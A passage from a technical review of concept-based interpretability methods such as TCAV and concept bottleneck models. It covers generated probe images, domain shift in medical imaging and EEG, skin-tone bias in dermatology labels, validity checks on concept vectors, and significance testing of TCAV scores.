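| "Striped" for zebra | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| "Spotted" for dalmatian | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
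| "Woven" for overskirt | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

These are averages over two layers in each of the four classifiers, and the individual scores vary widely. Still, an analyst using GPT-Image-1 images would conclude that spots matter little to the dalmatian class, while one using real photographs would conclude the opposite.

Astolfi and colleagues also used a second score, which measures the size of a concept's influence as well as its direction. Scores from real and generated images differed by about 0.04 on average, which is large relative to the average score with real images, about 0.07.

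In a final test, they used GPT-Image-1 to erase each concept from photographs of the class, for example the grass around a golf ball. The second score then fell by 0.031 on average with vectors from real images, but by at most 0.016 with vectors from generated images, so the latter were less sensitive to whether the concept was there.

The prompts may be part of the problem. The prompt for textures asked for "realistic, rich, colorful surfaces", which could add bright colour to concepts that have nothing to do with colour. A similarity of 0.54 is also hard to judge without knowing how well a second set of real photographs would have done. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.08 between two real collections, but they computed their vectors differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

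The images from GPT-Image-1, including the edited ones, cost about $150, and the other two generators ran for about 12 hours on one graphics card. This makes generated images practical for a first look at a long list of concepts. None of the 41 concepts was medical, so the study doesn't show whether generated images of skin lesions or retinas can be used to define a clinical sign.

### What carries over to a new domain

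A team that has built a good concept list for one hospital will want to use it at the next. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes three separate ways a concept bottleneck model can fail after such a move, each of which needs its own remedy. If the concept detectors fail because the images look different, the team needs new example images. If the second stage fails because some concepts have become more or less common, the team needs a new second stage. If the new domain needs concepts that are not on the list, the team needs to add them.

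For a list used with either TCAV or a bottleneck model, the work divides roughly as follows:

| Part of the list | In a new domain |
|---|---|
| Name | Keep it if local specialists use the word in the same sense |
| Definition | Keep it, but check that it describes how the sign looks there |
| Expected effect on the prediction | Check it against local data |
| Example images and negative set | Collect them again |
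| Concept vector | Compute it again, and always do so for a new model |
| Detection thresholds | Set them again on local images |
| Expert review | Repeat it with local specialists |

The vector has to be recomputed for a new model because each entry corresponds to a particular activation. Activation 200 in one network is unrelated to activation 200 in another, even if both networks do the same job equally well. If only the images change, the old vector may still work, but someone has to test it on the new images.

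Results on everyday photographs show why this test needs more than one number. Tětková and colleagues trained concept classifiers for bicycles, bottles, cats, potted plants and sheep on Wikimedia images and applied them to Pascal images, where they still detected the concepts quite well. In the later layers of networks fine-tuned for classification, the classifiers were right 73% to 97% of the time on Pascal, compared with 80% to 90% on Wikimedia.

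But when the researchers trained new vectors on Pascal, their cosine similarity with the Wikimedia vectors was only 0.2 to 0.5. Vectors trained on the same collection with different negative images had a similarity of 0.7 to 0.85. So a vector can still find cats in a new collection while pointing in a different direction from a vector trained there, and the two may give different sensitivity scores. A team that moves its concept list to a new collection should compare the sensitivity scores as well as the accuracy.

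### New hospitals and new cameras

In medicine, a different stain or camera can change how a concept looks. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, trained bottleneck models to identify five types of white blood cell from 11 concepts, including the colour of the cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus). The cytoplasm was mostly blue in the training images but pink in one of the two outside collections.

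One model's accuracy fell from 99.8% on its own collection to 80.3% on an outside collection and 37.4% on the collection with pink cytoplasm. A model with a different network design fell only to 84.1% and 75.1% on the same two collections. These figures measure accuracy on cell type, not on the concepts, so they don't show how much of the fall came from misread colours.

He and colleagues propose a repair that needs only a few labelled images of each cell type from the new site. They compare each concept's predicted values there with its values on the original data. They set a concept to zero if it has shifted for more than half of the cell types, and they double useful concepts that have become too weak. With four images per type, worst-case accuracy rose from 37.4% to 55.0%. But setting "cytoplasm colour" to zero repairs only the prediction, so a haematologist who reads the explanation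 learns nothing about the colour.

Storås and Sundgaard had a similar problem with retinal images. Their bottleneck model with six concepts could learn from only one source, because no other source had both disease grades and labels for all six. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for each grade) was 56.0% on a test set from that source and 39.9% on a test set from four sources, where guessing gives 20%. A version with only the four most common concepts could learn from more sources, and its balanced accuracy fell less, from 51.7% to 44.8%. The six-concept model did better only on the single-source test set, largely because of which images had labels.

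*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) tries to make concepts less dependent on any one hospital. A language model takes concepts from textbooks and PubMed, an index of medical research, and phrases them as questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?". A classifier for each concept then learns from a separate collection of images with written descriptions, so the training data for the diagnosis cannot affect the classifier.

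They tested this with deliberately misleading data. In one experiment, the positive training images came from one hospital and the negative ones from another, and the test images reversed the pattern. They did the same with sex, age, race and skin colour. Their models performed 41.8% better than standard ones on reversed X-rays and 22.9% better on reversed skin images. The result supports carrying concept names across sites, though real hospitals rarely differ so neatly. They also gave the models hints about whether each concept should count for or against a diagnosis, which may explain part of the gain.

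The expected effect of a concept can change too. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* describes how the developers of MONET, a tool that labels medical images with concepts, used it to audit a public archive of more than 70,000 skin images. They found that the links between concepts and benign or malignant lesions varied across parts of the archive. If hair is more common around harmless lesions at one clinic and around melanomas at another, a team that records only that hair suggests a harmless lesion will misread the second clinic's scores.

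### Redness on dark skin

Most of these medical results concern the final diagnosis, but a study of skin tone comes closer to measuring the concepts themselves. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the dermatologists who labelled SkinCon marked the same sign equally often on light and dark skin, comparing only images of the same disease.

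For erythema, or reddening of the skin, the odds ratio for dark skin compared with light skin was 0.17. If annotators marked erythema in half of the light-skin images of a disease, this ratio means they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skin images. They were more likely to mark darkened and lightened patches on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Papules and scale, two signs that don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

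Li and colleagues then trained a concept model on these labels and applied it to new images. The model predicted erythema less often on dark skin too (odds ratio 0.25), although it never received the patient's skin type. A team that used this model to find example images of "erythema" would collect mostly images of light skin, and the resulting vector would partly represent skin tone.

Software for finding labelling errors did not help. The researchers used three error detectors to search for images that SkinCon marks as free of erythema but that dermatologists had described as red in separate captions. The detectors found these images less reliably (AUCs of 0.48 to 0.65) than a simple rule based only on the diagnosis (0.72). All three relied on a model trained on the same labels, and such a model may reproduce their omissions.

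One detector could make the problem worse. When annotators had marked erythema as present, it flagged the label as a possible error about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin. A team that removed the flagged labels would therefore lose a larger share of the erythema labels on dark skin, which are already few.

The study cannot show which labels are wrong. Li and colleagues think annotators probably overlooked redness, which is harder to see on dark skin. They think the difference in darkened patches may be partly real, because inflammation more often leaves such patches on darker skin. They tried to confirm the missed redness from the captions, but the results were inconclusive. The dermatologists who wrote the captions had seen the same photographs and could have missed the same signs, so another expert who looks only at the photographs is not a fully independent check.

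They recommend reporting the odds ratio between skin tones for every concept, and describing colours in the guidelines as they appear on dark skin, where erythema often looks violet or dusky. The name "erythema" still applies in the new population, but the definition "red skin" does not. A team could also collect separate example images for light and dark skin, then check whether the vector from one group detects the sign in the other.

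### From images to brain recordings

Moving to a new medical specialty changes how the concepts look. The words may also mean something else, and the data may not be images. In *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024) applied TCAV to electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their network classifies one-minute recordings as normal or abnormal with 85.1% accuracy.

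They defined concepts in three ways, using 75 examples each:

- **Labelled events.** Specialists had marked spikes, two kinds of repeated epileptic discharge, eye movements, artefacts and background activity.
- **Frequency bands.** The researchers filtered real recordings to keep only one range of frequencies, such as theta waves (4 to 7 cycles per second). They also made artificial signals from sine waves.
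- **Patient records.** They grouped recordings by the patient's age and sex.

The artificial signals gave much the same result as the filtered recordings, with only theta and the slower delta waves significant. This is more encouraging for artificial examples than the result from image generators. A likely reason is that a formula can define a theta wave exactly, whereas nobody can write a formula for "fin".

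The team then tested whether the event concepts depended on the hospital that supplied the examples. The first set came from Temple University Hospital in the United States. For the second, an epilepsy specialist in Aachen, Germany, labelled recordings from 45 patients in the same way. The team had to leave out two of the six events because the Aachen unit rarely records them. Spikes had a significant effect on the "abnormal" output in every layer tested, with examples from either hospital. The other Aachen concepts mostly had low scores.

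Brenner and colleagues take this as evidence that the approach generalises, but the results for Aachen and Temple did not fully agree. When they compared the concepts with one another instead of with random recordings, eye movements from Aachen had a significant effect in three of the four layers, compared with at most one for those from Temple. The experiment also changed only the concept examples, while the network and the recordings used to compute the scores still came from Temple. The experiment therefore does not show that the network relies on the same concepts for patients in Aachen.

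Time also makes the examples harder to define. An event may last only a second or two, and an eye movement can occur during a spike, so an example of one may contain the other. A one-minute extract would probably contain several kinds of event, so the researchers cut out just the marked period, as one might crop an image, but some overlap remained. For age and sex, the concept classifiers did little better than guessing. Brenner and colleagues advise testing whether a concept is detectable before interpreting its score.

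They call for more work on defining and validating concepts for such signals. A name and a frequency range are not enough to define a concept such as theta waves, which are normal in a drowsy person but can be a sign of disease in someone who is awake. Medication can cause them too. A useful definition would have to specify the patient's state, and the examples would have to come from recordings in which that state was noted.

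## Checking that a concept vector matches its name

Well-chosen example images make it more likely that a vector represents its concept, but the analyst still has to test the vector itself, a step researchers often skip. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) observe that people scrutinise vectors discovered by software, because someone has to name them, but rarely question vectors trained on images of a named concept. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that use concept vectors in medical imaging and computer vision, and found that almost none had checked whether their vectors responded to other concepts, gave the same answer in every layer or depended on position in the image. Nicolson and colleagues think that Lucieri and colleagues' study of skin lesions, among others, could have benefited from all three checks.

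### Accuracy on held-out images

The easiest check is to measure the concept classifier's accuracy on probe images that were not used to train it. Kim and colleagues used a test set one third the size of the training set.

High accuracy on the training images is very weak evidence that a concept vector matches its name, because a layer usually has far more activations than the probe set has images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained classifiers for 148 everyday objects, using 50 images with each object and 50 without, and every classifier separated its training images perfectly. On new images, the average accuracy was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

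Accuracy close to chance should stop the analysis, but high accuracy is not enough to continue with confidence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this by building vectors that were wrong on purpose. For "horse", the procedure was as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to detect horses.
2. Run it on images without horses, and collect 50 that it mistakes for images with horses.
3. Train a second classifier to separate those 50 false alarms from other images without horses.

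The second classifier's training data contains no horses. Across the 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, only seven percentage points below ordinary classifiers. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

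Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary classifiers' accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the concept, such as grass around horses. They probably overestimate how much, because they picked the false alarms with the first classifier, so the second was bound to learn some of what the first responds to. Some false alarms may also share real features with the concept, as a cow shares four legs and a coat with a horse. Still, the experiment shows that a classifier can reach 74% accuracy without being trained on any examples of its concept.

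### Sorting unseen images

An analyst can check what a concept vector represents by taking images that were not used to train it and ranking them by the cosine similarity between their activations and the vector. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes. When they ranked pictures of neckties by their similarity to a "model women" vector, the top three all showed women wearing neckties. They suggest using such rankings to find biases in the example images. The "CEO" vector, for instance, seems to represent business clothing at least in part.

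Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ranked images by their "car" vector, and the top images showed roads, buildings and vegetation as well as cars. They then trained another vector to match the outlines of the cars, and its top images showed shiny metal parts instead.

All the images in that ranking contained cars. An auditor should also include images without the concept, because otherwise they can't tell whether an empty street scores as high as a car. Looking at images from the middle of the ranking also helps, since the top few may be extreme cases. The analysis should stop if images without the concept regularly outrank clear examples of it, or if the top images share something else that explains their position better than the concept does. For a medical sign, a specialist who does not know the vector's name should make that judgement.

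Looking through rankings takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the task. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic measures with human judgement on 60 concepts that bottleneck models had discovered without labels. In a survey, 45 people looked at highlighted image regions for these concepts and judged whether each concept had one meaning or several. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.698 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

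One automatic measure, the Visual Polysemanticity Score, uses a separate vision network to test whether the highlighted regions in the 15 images that most activate a concept fall into distinct visual groups. Its correlation with the human judgements was 0.513. The other, Concept Polysemantic Entropy, uses a vision-language model to describe the regions in short phrases and measures how varied the phrases are. Its correlation was only 0.175, which could easily be chance with 60 concepts. Alshami and colleagues report both correlations as statistically significant, but the weaker one has the smaller p-value (0.002 against 0.023), which is impossible if both come from the same concepts.

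A correlation of 0.513 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how people ranked the concepts. That is strong enough to help decide which of several thousand concepts a person should inspect first, but too weak to replace the inspection. A concept can also have a single meaning but the wrong name. If a vector named "irregular streaks" responded to melanomas in general, its top images might still look consistent.

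### Comparing related concepts

Vectors can also be compared with one another. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector *entangled* with a second concept if it separates images that show the second concept from images that do not. Write v₁ for the first concept's vector, and a₂⁺ and a₂⁻ for the activations of images with and without the second concept. The vector is entangled if

a₂⁺ · v₁ > a₂⁻ · v₁

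for every such pair of images. Suppose the vector for "red" is (0.6, 0.8). Two images with triangles have the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), which give dot products of 2.0 and 2.2. Two images without triangles have the activations (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which give 1.0 and 1.1. Both triangle images score higher than both of the others, so the "red" vector also detects triangles, and a TCAV score for "red" will include some of the model's response to triangles.

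Real vectors rarely meet this condition for every pair of images, since most do not separate even their own concept perfectly. Nicolson and colleagues therefore look at how much the two sets of dot products overlap and the cosine similarity between the concepts' vectors. They train 30 vectors per concept, each with a different random set of negatives, and average the similarity over pairs of vectors trained with different negative sets.

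*Elements* is a data set of computer-generated images, created to study entanglement where the right answer is known. Each image contains four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. Each combination of two or three of these properties is a class, such as "striped triangles" or "spotted blue squares", giving 69 classes in total. A network can only classify all of them correctly if it distinguishes every colour, shape and texture, so the researchers know which concepts an accurate network should use for each class.

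They trained networks on three versions of the data:

| Version | Rule | Similarity of "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Every combination is equally likely | No positive association |
| E2 | Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| E3 | All triangles are red and all red objects are triangles | Almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept |

For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in E1. In E2, "red" also scored high. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. They think it unlikely that the network used colour, because 2,374 of the 5,000 test images contained striped triangles and the network classified all of them correctly.

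That argument has a gap. In E2 every red object is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for triangles, recognise blue and green triangles by shape, and still make no mistakes. Showing the network red squares, which never occur in E2, would have tested this. Either way, we cannot separate the effect of colour from that of shape using the score alone.

In Elements, the vectors for mutually exclusive concepts, such as red, blue and green, often had negative similarities, so moving towards "red" also meant moving away from "blue" and "green". Nicolson and colleagues expect this to be rarer in natural images, where concepts are rarely so clearly exclusive.

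In Elements, the entanglement came from the network's training data, but it can also come from the images used for the audit. Rane and colleagues found this with a skin-cancer model that had learned to rely on the dark frame of a microscope lens. They added a timestamp, which the model had never seen in training, to some of the test images with the frame. When they varied how often the two artefacts appeared together, the share of total importance that ordinary concept vectors assigned to the timestamp ranged from 0.5% to 11%. Their own method, ICON, analyses all the concepts at once and attributes any overlap to the concept that contributes most. It kept the timestamp's share below 1%.

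If the similarity between two concept vectors contradicts what the concepts mean, neither concept's score should be interpreted. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* proposes forcing the vectors to be perpendicular, but the similarity is then low by design, so this check no longer provides evidence. The analyst would have to sort images again to see what the corrected vectors respond to.

### Comparing layers

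Analysts usually compute a concept's vector in one layer and report the result as a fact about the whole model. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether vectors for the same concept in two layers can mean exactly the same thing. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of an earlier layer into the activations a₂ of a later one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are *consistent* if, for every image,

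f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

The equation holds when a step along v₁ in the earlier layer has the same effect as a step along v₂ in the later one. The *consistency error* is the distance between the two sides of the equation.

Exact consistency almost never holds, partly because neural networks commonly use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Adding 2 to an activation of 3 raises the output by 2, from 3 to 5, but adding 2 to an activation of −1 raises it by only 1, from 0 to 1. No fixed step in the later layer can match both changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact consistency requires f to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats after every step of v₁, which is very unlikely in a real network. With "striped" vectors in a standard network, the error stayed above zero even when they adjusted v₂ to minimize it.

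Some inconsistency between layers is normal because each layer holds a somewhat different version of the concept. When the researchers generated images to match their "car" vectors, the earlier layers produced box-like shapes and the later ones produced recognisable sections of cars.

Trouble starts when the layers' TCAV scores disagree about the direction of an effect. To measure this, Nicolson and colleagues compare each layer's score with the average score of random vectors, which is usually close to 0.5:

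layer consistency score = |2 × (share of layers above the random average − 0.5)|

The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. If three of four layers are above the random average, the result is |2 × (0.75 − 0.5)| = 0.5. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for selected everyday concepts and classes. But 23% of the results for Elements and 14% of those for everyday images were 0.5 or lower.

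A concept classifier's accuracy does not show which layer's results are reliable. In the Elements dataset, "cross" counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although the concept classifiers were more than 93% accurate in both. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues similarly found that a step towards "dog" raised the output for dog breeds more than for other classes in most layers they tested, but had no clear effect in several late layers. They attribute the lack of a clear effect to vectors that did not match the concept well.

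The analyst should choose several layers before seeing any TCAV scores. If equally accurate vectors give scores on opposite sides of the average for random vectors, the analyst should report the result as inconclusive. Layers followed only by linear operations are unsuitable because their gradient is the same for every image, so a single vector's score can only be 0 or 1.

### Mapping where the vector responds

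In a convolutional network, the type behind most of the results above, a layer's activations form a grid that roughly follows the layout of the image. Each position on the grid has its own list of numbers. A vector can therefore represent "stripes on the left" when its name says only "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues call a vector *spatially dependent* if its dot product is always higher for images with the concept in one place than for images with it in another:

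a(place 1) · v > a(place 2) · v

To find such vectors, they arrange the entries of v on the same grid and compute the length of the list at each position:

S(h, w) = √(sum of the squared entries of v at row h, column w)

A position with the entries 3 and 4 has a *spatial norm* of 5. Parts of the image where the norm is close to zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score.

Spatial dependence can be useful if the analyst creates it deliberately. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". Vectors from images with stripes on the left scored high for this class, while those from images with stripes on the right often scored no higher than random vectors. This showed that the network's response to stripes depended on their position.

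A concept vector can also easily become sensitive to image location by accident. For "striped" in everyday photographs, each vector had a patchy map that changed with the randomly chosen negative examples, and only the average over many vectors was even.

Spatial norms describe the vector as a whole. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead map its response to a particular image, by multiplying the vector and the activations entry by entry and adding up the products at each position. They spread the classifier's constant term evenly over the grid, so the values on the map add up to the classifier's total score for the image. For "building", the maps often highlighted an upper corner of the photograph. They suspect that the vector was responding to sky as a sign of an outdoor scene, although a sky detector should have highlighted the whole sky. The corner highlighting was less common when the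 vector had the same weights at every position.

Bottleneck models can also respond to the wrong place in an image. Alshami and colleagues tested six of them on photographs of animals and objects with outlined parts, and measured how much of each concept's heatmap fell inside the right outline. Five of the models predicted the parts with 96% to 97% accuracy, but for all six, only about 6% to 7% of the heatmap fell in the right area. High accuracy is easier to reach here because most of the 89 parts are missing from any given photograph, while small parts make a high heatmap share harder to reach. The share also depends on the heatmap method. On bird photographs, it was 26% to 40% with one method and 53% to 68% with another, for the same models.

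If a concept vector responds mainly where the concept cannot appear, the analysis should stop. A response in the right place is weaker evidence that the vector matches its name, because other features may occur there too.

### The melanoma re-analysis

Nicolson and colleagues ran their checks on a melanoma classifier. They based the exercise on an earlier analysis by Yan and colleagues, which used images that are not public. They trained a standard network on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images, to distinguish melanomas from other lesions. The network reached an AUC of 0.91.

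The concept images came from derm7pt, which labels structures such as streaks and blood vessels as regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical), or absent. These labels gave 12 clinical concepts. The researchers labelled three artefacts themselves: rulers, black corners left by a round lens opening, and blacked-out borders. They used 70 images per concept and trained 30 vectors for each.

Many classifiers for clinical concepts did little better than guessing when the negatives were random images. The researchers therefore switched to negatives in which the structure was labelled "absent".

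| Vectors | Accuracy on held-out images | Comparison of opposed concepts | TCAV scores across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical, random negatives | 50–65% | Not unusually alike | Many consistent |
| Clinical, "absent" negatives | 60–75% | Often more alike than other pairs | Many consistent |
| Artefacts | 80–90% | No opposed pairs | Often not significant, and contradictory for rulers |

According to the scores, irregular and atypical structures favoured melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the artefacts often had no significant effect. Someone who looked only at these scores could have reported that the classifier uses much the same signs as a human expert.

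Nicolson and colleagues rejected the scores because they did not trust the vectors. Vectors trained with random negatives barely detected their concepts, and those trained with "absent" negatives failed the similarity check. The researchers expected opposed concepts to have negative similarities, or at least lower ones than other pairs, but "regular vessels" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vessels" and of zero or less with every other concept.

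A similarity of 0.11 is far above chance, though low in absolute terms. These layers have around 100,000 activations or more, and random directions in a space that large almost always have a similarity within 0.01 of zero. The pattern across concepts is also more informative than this single figure.

According to Nicolson and colleagues, the likely cause is that the two concepts shared their negative images. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (0, 0) for lesions without visible vessels, (3, 1) for lesions with regular vessels and (3, −1) for lesions with irregular vessels. The vectors from the first group to each of the others have a similarity of 0.8, because both mostly represent the presence of vessels. Only the second activation separates regular from irregular vessels. A high score for "irregular vessels" could then mean that the model responds to any vessels. A relative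 vector, trained on irregular against regular vessels, would remove the shared part.

Agreement between layers does not solve this, since the same flaw in the probe set affects every layer. Agreement with medical knowledge does not solve it either, because these vectors, like Lucieri and colleagues', may point partly towards melanoma itself. They would then give plausible scores even if the model ignores the structures. That would also explain why the scores changed so little when the negative set and the accuracy changed, although Nicolson and colleagues did not test this explanation.

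The maps of the clinical vectors showed nothing wrong, but they could not confirm that the vectors matched their names. All the vectors responded in the centre of the image, where the data set requires the lesion to be, and a vector for melanoma would respond there too.

The maps were more informative for the artefacts. In the earlier layers, the vector for dark corners responded in the corners, but the one for dark borders responded mainly at the top. The researchers suspected that their examples had too many borders there, so they flipped images at random and trained new vectors for all three artefacts. The map for dark borders hardly changed, but accuracy improved and more of the TCAV scores became significant.

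These vectors were considered good enough to use, but the scores were still inconclusive. Rulers had a positive effect in one layer and a negative effect in another, although the accuracies of the two classifiers differed by less than one percentage point. The model seemed sensitive to dark corners, but the scores varied widely.

### What the expert writes down first

The similarity check worked because the researchers could say what they had expected. Without stated expectations, almost any pattern can seem reasonable afterwards. In everyday photographs, Nicolson and colleagues found that the concepts most similar to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". "Hedge" made sense to them once they noticed that many of the example hedges grew beside a path or road. But that overlap was a fault in the probe set, and "hedge" would have stood out as a surprise if they had listed the concepts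 they expected.

For medical concepts, a clinician should write this list before anyone computes a vector. For skin lesions, it might begin like this:

| Relation | Example | Expected similarity | Possible cause if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble each other | Dark corners and dark borders | Higher than with signs inside the lesion | One vector represents something other than a dark edge |
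| Exclude each other | Regular and irregular vessels | Negative, or lower than for other pairs | Both vectors represent vessels in general |
| Accompany each other | Redness and scaling | Somewhat positive | If very high, the probe sets may not separate the two signs |
| Unrelated | Rulers and the blue-whitish veil | Close to zero | The example images share a source or a diagnosis |

The clinician needs to know the negative set when filling in the table. Regular and irregular vessels are opposites when contrasted with each other, but when each is contrasted with bare skin, some similarity between their vectors is natural because both are vessels. When signs occur together, the table needs a note explaining why. The analyst can report their joint effect if they occur together in patients, but the team needs other pictures if this happens only in one hospital's pictures.

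Cosine similarities are hard to judge because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), a study of language models, uses accuracy instead. It tests each concept's classifier on the labels of every other concept. The expected accuracy is high on the classifier's own concept, at chance on unrelated concepts, and below chance on mutually exclusive alternatives. For example, a classifier for texts about science should do worse than guessing at finding texts about a different subject. Classifiers trained to choose between several alternatives met all three expectations.

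The same test would suit the melanoma concepts. Among lesions with visible vessels, a classifier for regular vessels should do worse than chance at finding irregular ones. If it does better than chance, the vector probably represents vessels in general. An unexpected result can also mean that the clinician was wrong about which signs occur together, so the team should recheck the images before changing the vector or the list.

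## Checking that the sensitivity score is stable

A vector's TCAV score can change whenever the analyst draws new random images, even if the vector matches its name. Any set of images, however arbitrary, will also produce a vector and a score. Analysts therefore repeat the calculation many times and test whether chance could explain the result.

### The original significance test

Kim and colleagues train each vector many times, typically 500, with the same concept images but a fresh batch of random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect:

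t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of the scores. With 500 runs, t would be above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time by chance alone. Kim and colleagues use a stricter test with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, which they set at two. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but it failed the test, so they left it out.

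Passing the test shows only that the average score, over many draws of random images, is not exactly 0.5. The difference can be trivial. Suppose the average is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.1. With 20 runs, t is 0.02 / (0.1 / √20), or about 0.9, which is not significant. With 500 runs, t rises to about 4.5, which is highly significant, although the effect is just as small. An analyst can therefore make almost any deviation from 0.5 significant by adding runs, which takes only more computing time.

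The 500 runs also share a single sample of concept images, and only the random images change between runs. Suppose someone picks 50 holiday photographs at random and calls them a concept. All 500 vectors will point partly towards whatever those photographs happen to have in common, so the scores might cluster around 0.7, and the test would find a significant effect.

### Comparing with random concepts

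An analyst can also compare the concept's scores with scores from random concepts, which avoids assuming that random concepts average 0.5. For the random concepts, Nicolson and colleagues train vectors to separate one set of random images from another. They then compare the average scores using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, and require a p-value below 0.01. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes a similar control group.

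However, this test still compares averages, so a concept can pass it even when its scores are not unusual among the random scores. Suppose the random scores are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, and the concept's scores cluster around 0.7. With enough runs, the difference in averages will be significant, even though half of the random scores are at least as far from 0.5 as 0.7 is.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, use a permutation test instead. They shuffle the labels between the concept images and the comparison images, train a vector on the shuffled labels and compute its score. They repeat this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as far from neutral as the real one. More shuffles make the p-value more precise but do not push it towards zero.

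They tried their method and TCAV on pairs where they expected no effect, such as textures for the class "great white shark". They also replaced TCAV's derivative with a larger step along the vector, and counted how often the step raised the probability of the class. The table gives the share of texture tests that wrongly found an effect, before any correction for multiple tests:

| Significance test | With TCAV's sensitivity | With a larger step |
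|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Shuffled labels | 60% | 13% |

These figures fit 15 tests (three textures in five layers), so 13% would be two false alarms. The researchers chose the pairs by intuition and did not know whether the network ignored texture when recognising sharks, so some results counted as false alarms may be correct. But the same pairs gave very different results depending on the statistical test, which is good evidence that the t-test is too lenient.

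### Many concepts, classes and layers

Each combination of concept, class and layer is a separate test, so an audit of six signs of eye disease, five disease grades and four layers involves 120 tests. If the model used none of the signs, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce six significant results on average. Halving the threshold, as Kim and colleagues do, would reduce that average to three.

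A full Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 120, giving about 0.0004. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it can make the analyst miss real effects, especially because neighbouring layers often give similar results, so their tests are not really separate. A permutation test would also need at least 2,400 shuffles to measure a p-value as small as the threshold, since with 500 shuffles the smallest p-value above zero is 0.002.

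The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. Every result up to the last one that meets its threshold counts as significant. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.6, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant, while only the first would be under Bonferroni.

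Neither correction makes up for a test that produces p-values that are far too small. In the experiment by Pfau and colleagues, TCAV with its t-test still had a false positive rate of 100% after a Bonferroni correction, while the rate for their own method fell to 0%.

### More random images do not always help

Wenkmann and Garreau show that using more random images makes the vector more stable, but not necessarily the score. They measure a vector's variance by adding up the variances of its entries across repeated draws. With the concept images fixed, this total falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, so ten times as many random images give about a tenth of the variance. They prove this for several ways of computing the vector, under mild assumptions, and confirm it in experiments on images, text and tables. The sensitivity of any single image becomes more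 stable at the same rate.

The variance of the TCAV score often falls at first, then levels off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to "borderline" images, whose sensitivity is so close to zero, or exactly zero, that a tiny change in the concept vector can flip the sensitivity's sign.

For example, turning the vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) flips the sign of the sensitivity for image 4 of the five zebra images used earlier, which raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8.

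Image 4's gradient is (0.5, −0.5), so its sensitivity is exactly zero when the vector's two entries are equal, at about (0.71, 0.71). If the vector converges to that point as N grows, the sensitivity's sign will keep flipping between runs even as the fluctuations shrink. About half of the runs will give a score of 0.6 and half 0.8, however many random images are used. If the vector converges to (0.6, 0.8) instead, the flips will eventually become rare and the variance will fall to almost nothing. The instability is therefore permanent only for images whose sensitivity is exactly zero, and for others it just takes longer to disappear. The experiments used at most 300 random images per run, too few to show whether the variance levels off or keeps falling slowly.

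The size of the remaining variation differs a lot between models. For three textures in one layer of an image network, the curve fitted to the results levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.04, which would rarely change a conclusion. In one layer of a network that classifies film reviews, the curve levels off at 0.15.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random images into several modest batches, training one vector per batch and averaging the scores. With s independent runs, the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/s. They recommend one large batch instead if the analyst needs a stable vector rather than a stable score, for example to correct a model's bias.

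### A smooth replacement for the sign count

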